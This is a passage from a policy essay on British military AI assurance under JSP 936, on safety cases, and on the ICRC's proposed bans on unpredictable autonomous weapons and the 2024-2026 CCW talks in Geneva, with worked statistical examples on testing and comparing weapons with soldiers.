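JSP 936 has no worked examples, so the two here are illustrations, and their ratings are guesses at what a sensible team would decide. One program forecasts which aircraft pumps will fail, while mechanics continue their normal inspections. The other marks possible missile launchers in drone video for officers who choose targets.

| Step | Parts forecaster | Target-recognition tool |
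|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Aircraft grounded for lack of a pump | Civilians killed after a wrong label |
| Likely rating | Minor | Severe |
| Approval | A manager in the Royal Air Force | The second permanent under secretary or a minister |
| Performance target | At least as good as the current forecast | A very low rate of civilian vehicles marked as launchers |
| Unusual conditions to test | A sudden rise in flying hours | Snow, smoke, decoys and camouflage |
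| Checks in service | Compare forecasts with failures each month | Review a sample from every mission |

Most of the compulsory steps are the same for both. Each team must analyse hazards, record where its data came from and keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification. It must test the system up to the limits of its operating conditions and show that the system behaves safely beyond them. The model must come with a record of its assumptions and known errors. After an update, the team must retest the old behaviour as well as test the new.

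The two projects differ mainly in how much evidence they need, because confidence in a system must match the risk of its failure. The forecaster's team might be satisfied if the program catches 59 failing pumps in a row, which rules out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. The other team might want 2,995 civilian vehicles in a row without a false label, which rules out a false-label rate of 0.1% or more with the same confidence. JSP 936 gives neither number, so another team with the same tool could choose a much weaker test. For projects rated major or higher, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

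A team may argue that its system is at least as good as the people or software it replaces. This argument works well for pump forecasts, because the air force has records of its old ones. It is weaker for targets, because a tool with the same error rate as people makes more mistakes if it nominates more targets. If people choose 20 targets a day and get 2% wrong, they make an average of 0.4 mistakes a day, while a tool that nominates 200 at the same error rate makes an average of four.

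If a system in operation behaves outside its acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The air force can easily go back to its old pump forecasts, but a targeting staff that has lost the habit of searching video by eye may be reluctant to switch its tool off during a battle. The staff should therefore practise working without the tool.

### How a safety case works

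British defence safety relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Teams must include the risks of AI in the safety case for the wider system. A safety case is one form of assurance case, which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes in *Argument-based assurance cases* as a set of claims, arguments and evidence.

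Suppose an army wants to fly an uncrewed cargo aircraft between two bases, over farmland. The main claim is that the flights are safe enough for people on the ground. The engineers break it into three smaller claims and find evidence for each:

- The aircraft crashes no more than once in 10,000 flying hours. About 30,000 hours without a crash would support this with 95% confidence.
- A crash on this route has no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of killing somebody. A population map and the size of the aircraft support this.
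- The aircraft stays on the route, even under jamming. Flight tests with false navigation signals support this.

Together, these claims imply at most about one fatal crash in 10 million flying hours. If the army moved the route over a town, where a crash had a one-in-five chance of killing somebody, the figure would rise to one in 50,000 hours. The second claim would then be false, even though the aircraft was as reliable as before, and a reviewer could see where the argument had failed.

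A fixed pass mark would ignore where an aircraft flies. If the rule allowed no more than one crash in 100,000 hours, it would ban this aircraft even over farmland. A better aircraft that just met the mark could fly over the town, where it would be 20 times as likely to kill somebody in a given hour.

The drawback is that judging an argument is harder than applying a pass mark. Two auditors can read the same safety case and disagree about whether it is good enough, a problem that came up in the workshops behind *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). People can also write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger,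 largely because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

The two methods can work together. A safety case can include the reasons why the army chose a limit of one crash in 10,000 hours for this route, and testers can then check the system against that limit. For common uses, the ministry could publish a minimum standard and let teams argue for exceptions.

### When a tool moves into riskier use

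The pump forecaster's minor rating is justified only while mechanics keep inspecting the pumps. Suppose a squadron lengthens the time between inspections by 10% after a good year, and later by another 10%. After eight such increases, the interval has more than doubled. Each increase looked unimportant, but mechanics now have far fewer chances to find a fault that the program misses.

JSP 936 has several rules against this. A team must repeat the risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope or outputs suggest a different level of risk. When the context of use changes, the team must re-examine how people control the system. Before anyone reuses a model, the person who owns the risk must know the model's weaknesses. When a system passes to another organisation, that organisation's responsible AI officer must accept the risk.

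These rules depend on somebody noticing the change. For example, intelligence analysts might use the recognition tool to count vehicles, and a targeting cell might start copying launcher positions from their map. Transferring the tool to the cell would have prompted a review, but the cell copied only the results. The duty to monitor operating conditions might not help either, since the weather and the vehicles could be the same.

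An approval could therefore name the permitted uses and readers, and expire after a year. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that contracts specify in advance what should prompt a decision to retrain a model, such as worsening performance or reports from operators, and who makes that decision. The ministry could do the same for changes of use, so that any extension of an inspection interval or request from a targeting cell would trigger a new rating.

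A system can also become riskier even when its use stays the same, because enemies adapt and data changes. CSIS points out that a system that tested well can fail six months later, and that the ministry hasn't yet turned its monitoring duty into concrete contract terms. A supplier may therefore have no paid obligation to check whether performance has declined.

### Who checks the ministry's judgement

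Teams have a reason to rate their projects too low, since a moderate rating keeps the decision inside their own organisation. JSP 936 accepts that people will see ethical risks differently. The ministry's remedy is Part 2 of the policy, a toolkit for rating risks, but *Supporting Resources*, a web page for teams developing defence AI, says the toolkit isn't available to the public. Outsiders therefore can't see what separates a major risk from a severe one. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook with templates for recording a system's risks and limits. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker describes the templates as support for repeated checks instead of a single one. CSIS wants the ministry to also publish the minimum evidence for each rating.

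All the approvers also belong to the ministry. Ministers do answer to Parliament, and large projects are advised, but not required, to have independent ethics assurance. An ethics panel that includes academics and critics had met ten times by October 2025, but it advises on policy and reviews case studies, and JSP 936 doesn't give it the power to stop a project. The policy also doesn't create an equivalent of the independent American test office.

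The ministry's own assessment, *Laying the Groundwork*, is fairly candid. It describes the ministry's responsible AI work as being at "a formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem across all the organisations' statements. It doesn't say how many projects received each rating, how many ratings later rose or whether anyone withdrew a system. Publishing this information would show whether the scheme ever changes a decision, and would reveal little to an enemy.

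Outside assessments also find the policy stronger on paper than in practice. A parliamentary inquiry in 2025 found that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy, according to CSIS. Cockburn and Farrow (2026) identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate. They concluded that it is a foundation but still needs better methods, guidance and skills, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry uses AI. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, so openness seems more urgent. Without published ratings or failure records, outsiders can judge the procedure but not whether it has made any system safer.

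Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence is speeding up its adoption of AI. Since April 2026 it has had a three-month route for buying software and AI. In a June letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), its leaders promised staff the most advanced models "as soon as possible across all classifications". According to the letter, the ministry will develop a legal and ethical framework for AI and plans to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". Quick tests could screen out bad models, but they can't replace trials that use the data, enemy tactics and tired reviewers expected in a particular task.

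NATO's responsible-AI principles, adopted in 2021, are less specific than the British policy. They don't set risk ratings or approval levels, so two allies can both accept them and still disagree about who must approve a targeting tool. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Britain's five are broadly similar but don't include a separate principle for governability, which includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. JSP 936 instead covers this in its rules on human responsibility and on halting unsafe systems. When the ministry wrote JSP 936, a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. If that standard included minimum evidence for each kind of use, British teams would have a benchmark that their own ministry had not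 set alone.

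## The proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

British policy lets a senior official or a minister approve almost any military AI system if the evidence matches the risk. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks certain autonomous weapons should be banned, including those whose effects people can't foresee well enough. States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 they agreed on a text that doesn't mention predictability, and in November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

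### What the Red Cross proposes

On 12 May 2021, the ICRC recommended two bans to all states, according to its *Autonomous weapons*. The first would cover any autonomous weapon whose design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining its effects. The ICRC (2022) gives the indiscriminate effects of such weapons as the main reason for this ban. The second would cover autonomous weapons that target people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons, but only with limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an attack, and with a supervisor who can step in or switch the weapon off.

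The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording the ban on targeting people to cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". A drone programmed to recognise tanks would apparently fall outside the ban, even though it would kill the crew. The ICRC treats people differently because such a weapon might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, police forces might adopt it, and armed groups might get hold of it.

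The same paper would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying troops may be back on its civilian route by the time the weapon finds it.

The proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons builds on the existing rule of distinction. Additional Protocol I treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders therefore have to forecast an attack's effects before launching it, but the user of an autonomous weapon can't know exactly what it will strike (ICRC, 2026).

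Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers. If the drone attacks only launchers, the commander can look at where launchers might park, count the houses nearby and estimate the harm. If it sometimes attacks delivery vans too, the commander would also need to know how often it does so and where the vans will be. Without that information, the commander can't weigh the expected harm against the value of the launchers. On the ICRC's reasoning, a commander who uses the drone anyway has broken the rules even if it happens to hit only launchers, because the commander could not estimate the harm beforehand.

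States have accepted part of this reasoning. According to an ICRC submission to the UN Secretary-General, government experts confirmed in 2023 that obeying the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions requires control over autonomous weapons. States disagree about whether that calls for new law.

### The talks in Geneva

The CCW has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. Between 2024 and 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, known as the GGE on LAWS, spent 30 days drafting "elements" of a possible agreement. Its treatment of predictability changed several times:

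| Draft | What it required |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | No use of a weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires |
| July 2026 | Also "adequately predictable and reliable" target selection, with traceability and explainability |
| 3 September 2026 | Apparently the same terms, with more explanation of what they meant |
| 4 September 2026 (adopted) | No mention of predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability |

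The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) also called for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. It didn't use the words "predictable" or "reliable", and some participants in informal talks complained that the chair had left out language they had agreed earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The words returned in July. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledged when presenting the September draft that some delegations didn't regard its terminology as agreed legal terms, and a day later the terms were gone. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

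The adopted text keeps some of the idea. The chair told a later meeting that it requires control and human judgement, and measures that allow people to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. But a commander can understand that a weapon might attack either a launcher or a van without knowing which it is likely to attack. The text also isn't binding, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

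The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting, held a week after the text was adopted, where the big military powers explained what they wanted next. Russia argued that existing law already applies, saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. The United States asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also wanted to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported developing rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept, but didn't ask for a treaty in its short statement.

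Austria replied in effect that more discussion would settle nothing. It led the push for a binding protocol together with Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Panama doubted the value of repeating the past ten years and suggested cutting the meetings to five days if states would not negotiate. By early September, 70 of the convention's members had backed negotiations based on the experts' text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that the chair, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, proposed 30 days of negotiations to complete a draft protocol by 2028.

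The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting "an international instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts may now write an actual agreement but could spend two years on a text that Russia and the United States will accept only if it is non-binding.

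### How predictable is "sufficiently" predictable?

A serious objection to the ICRC's proposed ban is that there is no agreed measure of "sufficiently", so two states could sign it and then approve very different weapons. The July draft added "adequately", but that word has the same problem.

An Australian delegate suggested that a system should be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment" and keep its use lawful, according to a United Nations transcript. This is a better starting point, and it could become a practical test in which a weapon is predictable enough for an attack if the remaining uncertainty about what it will do couldn't change a careful commander's decision.

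For example, suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar in farmland and judges that more than 0.5 expected civilian deaths would be excessive. If the weapon strays to another target, it will kill about five people, so the chance of straying has to be below 10% to keep expected deaths below 0.5. Testers can rule out a rate of 10% or more, with 95% confidence, after 29 trials in which the weapon never strays. After only seven such trials, the true rate could still be as high as 35%, which would mean about 1.7 expected deaths. The commander wouldn't know whether the attack was lawful, so the weapon would fail the test.

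If the radar stood beside a market where a stray strike would kill 50 people, the chance of straying would have to be below 1%, which takes 299 trials to show. A weapon with a given test record can therefore be sufficiently predictable for use in a field but not beside a market.

The figure of 0.5 is invented. The law has never defined "excessive" as a number, so two honest commanders might choose different limits, a difficulty they already face with every bomb. The test at least requires them to write down a limit and show that the evidence meets it. The experts could spend part of their two years agreeing how to run such trials, which would help even if states made the final text voluntary.

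It is less clear that people need to be able to explain a weapon's effects in addition to predicting them. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that a soldier who knows when a weapon works and when it doesn't does not need to know why. Armies have long worked with dogs on that basis. Explanations mainly help designers and the engineers who fix faults.

Soldiers need to be able to predict what a weapon will do, but a treaty also has to cover designers. For example, if software recognised tanks by the tracks they leave in snow, its crew could predict it almost perfectly all winter, but it would fail without warning in spring. An engineer who could explain how it recognised tanks would have found the fault before then. States could require crews to show that they can predict the weapon's behaviour, and makers to explain the weapon well enough to say when those predictions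 will stop working.

### Shells and soldiers are unpredictable too

Armies already use weapons and soldiers whose behavior they can't fully predict. Artillery shells scatter around their aim point, and soldiers panic or misread what they see. Anti-radiation missiles, which have selected their own targets for decades, generally fly at the strongest radio source in view and can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian one. If states banned every weapon with some uncertainty about its effects, they would have few left.

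The ICRC asks only that a weapon's effects be "sufficiently" predictable, a standard that works well for artillery shells. A gunner doesn't know exactly where the next shell will land but can draw a circle on a map that will contain nearly all of them, then check whether anybody lives inside it. The operator of a drone that occasionally mistakes a van for a launcher can't draw such a circle, because the error could occur wherever there is a van.

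*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, treats an anti-radiation missile that hits a civilian transmitter as an example of predictable misbehaviour, because its users should have expected this and were negligent to fire it there. The article concludes that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task with a particular user. For example, a rifle that rarely jams in a forest may jam constantly in a desert unless the marine carrying it keeps cleaning out the sand.

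That argument is compatible with much of the ICRC's proposed ban, which covers how an army uses a weapon as well as its design. The missile could be legal over an empty desert and illegal near an airport. But the argument makes it harder to justify banning any design outright, since a weapon that is far too unpredictable to use in a city might be predictable in a minefield.

A weapon that changed its own targets or area of operation during a mission would be a good candidate for an outright ban, because the version that attacked would never have been tested. The December draft called for measures to stop a system from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through learning during use. After the experts adopted their final text, France listed limits of this kind among the missing elements. They may be the easiest of those elements to restore, since a force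 that cares about its own safety has little reason to want such a weapon.

### A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) warns against autonomous weapons by describing a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led an American Ranger platoon. The platoon had been fighting for 20 hours when radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he let them fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

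Ramos's mistake could also be read as an argument against a ban. He had excellent soldiers, air support and several sources that agreed, and he still got it wrong. A machine would not have been exhausted. If an autonomous weapon made fewer such mistakes than people do, banning it would mean accepting deaths that an army could have prevented. Russia makes a version of this argument to the CCW, saying that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war.

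Ramos replies that close combat depends on judgement and that AI only computes. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from the context. The example shows why the task is hard, but it doesn't prove that no machine could ever do it. Testers can run the software on a thousand such scenes and count its mistakes, whether or not it exercises judgement. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. The dispute is therefore about what evidence would be enough to justify using them in ground combat.

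An obvious standard would be human performance. If soldiers attack the wrong target 3% of the time and a weapon does so 2% of the time, use the weapon. But an average can hide where the mistakes happen, as in this invented example:

| Attacks | Wrong strikes by soldiers | Wrong strikes by the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in open country | 18 (2%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| 100 in towns | 12 (12%) | 18 (18%) |
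| All 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 20 (2%) |

The weapon makes ten fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, but it makes more than they do in towns. An army that used the weapon only in open country and soldiers in towns would make 14 mistakes, fewer than either would make alone. If 900 of the next 1,000 attacks took place in towns, soldiers would make about 110 mistakes and the weapon about 162, so the weapon has to be compared with soldiers in the same surroundings.

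It also has to be with the right soldiers. The *Ethics and Armed Forces* article rejects a direct contest between machine and human, because people choose where to send an autonomous weapon, maintain it and respond when the enemy interferes. It would compare soldiers who use autonomous weapons with soldiers who use ordinary ones. Ramos suggests another alternative when he says that AI might have changed the outcome in 2009 by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. If soldiers with that kind of help made ten mistakes in 1,000 attacks, a weapon that made 20 would no longer be the humane choice, even though it beat soldiers without help. (Where jamming cuts every link, of course, that help may not be available.)

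### Errors that arrive together

Two forces with similar average error rates can present very different risks. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks a day and each attack has an independent 3% chance of being wrong. They will make ten or more mistakes on fewer than one day in 1,000. Now suppose an autonomous weapon also carries out 100 attacks a day and makes no mistakes on 49 days out of 50, but on the other day the light or weather makes it misidentify every target. Its average error rate is only 2%, but about once every seven weeks it makes 100 mistaken attacks in a single day.

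A commander who found the cause of the weapon's failures before the enemy did could keep it switched off in the conditions that trigger them, and it would then be far safer than the soldiers. Knowing when the weapon fails may therefore be more useful than improving its average performance.

The kind of mistake a weapon makes also matters to civilians. People who live near a war learn what frightens soldiers, so they slow down at checkpoints, keep their hands visible and don't run. These habits don't always save them, but people can learn them only because human mistakes are fairly familiar. A farmer can't know that a neural network will mistake his irrigation pipe for a rocket tube at a certain angle, so he can't do anything to look harmless.

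### How much better than a soldier?

In practice, even a rule that required weapons only to match human performance would probably demand more, because testers have to prove that a weapon meets the standard. If soldiers are wrong 3% of the time, 99 test attacks without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that a weapon does better. A weapon that was wrong 0.1% of the time would pass this test about nine times in ten, but one that was wrong 2% of the time would pass only about once in seven, even though it is better than soldiers. Testers could allow some mistakes in a longer test, but they would need about 1,600 attacks to have an 80% chance of proving such a small advantage, and they would have to repeat the test in each kind of environment.

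This requirement will sometimes keep a slightly better weapon out of use. That is a real drawback, but it seems acceptable when the weapon will attack near civilians, because field conditions are usually harsher than trials and a small measured advantage could easily disappear. There is much less reason to insist on the requirement for weapons used against missiles over open sea, where a mistake is less likely to kill a bystander and a delay may let a missile sink a ship.

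Civilian regulators ask for more than a low error rate. The ICRC (2019) noted that standards for autopilots, industrial robots and self-driving cars include strict requirements for human supervision, switching the machine off and limits on where it operates. Matching human performance is therefore better as a minimum than as the whole standard. A weapon should do at least as well as well-equipped soldiers in each setting where an army will use it, and its commanders should know which mistakes it still makes and be able to limit them.

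The ICRC would still ban a weapon that met this standard if it targeted people. The case for that ban depends only partly on errors. A good enough weapon might recognise a surrendering soldier more reliably than a frightened young soldier does, and since it has no life to protect, it could hold its fire for longer. A state that makes this claim should have to prove it in trials with people who surrender, lie wounded or carry tools. But no trial can rule out that police forces or armed groups will get the same weapon and use it differently. That risk becomes more serious as the weapon gets better, and it is the best reason to keep the ban even if machines eventually outperform soldiers.

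### Who answers for the mistake

Ramos told his commander immediately that the order had been his decision and his responsibility. This didn't help the two wounded men, but it meant the Army could question him about what he had known and why he had believed it. If an autonomous weapon had fired, responsibility might have been divided among a commander, a programmer and a tester, each of whom could have blamed the others.

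The December draft says that people and states remain responsible and can't transfer that responsibility to machines. This principle is sound but hard to apply to an unpredictable weapon. If nobody could have foreseen that a drone would attack a van, a court will struggle to find anyone at fault. But if testing had shown that the drone attacks vans in 2% of flights, a commander who launched it over a busy road anyway is plainly at fault. Armies therefore have a reason not to investigate their weapons' mistakes, because what they learn makes their own officers easier to blame.

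States could deal with this by requiring a written forecast before an army uses an autonomous weapon in a new setting. The forecast would list the kinds of object the weapon may strike, the area, the time limit and the highest rate of wrong strikes consistent with the evidence. The officer who signed it would be accountable for accepting those risks. If the weapon then did something outside the forecast, the army would stop using it in that setting until somebody found out why, and the officials who approved the test evidence would have to explain what they had missed.
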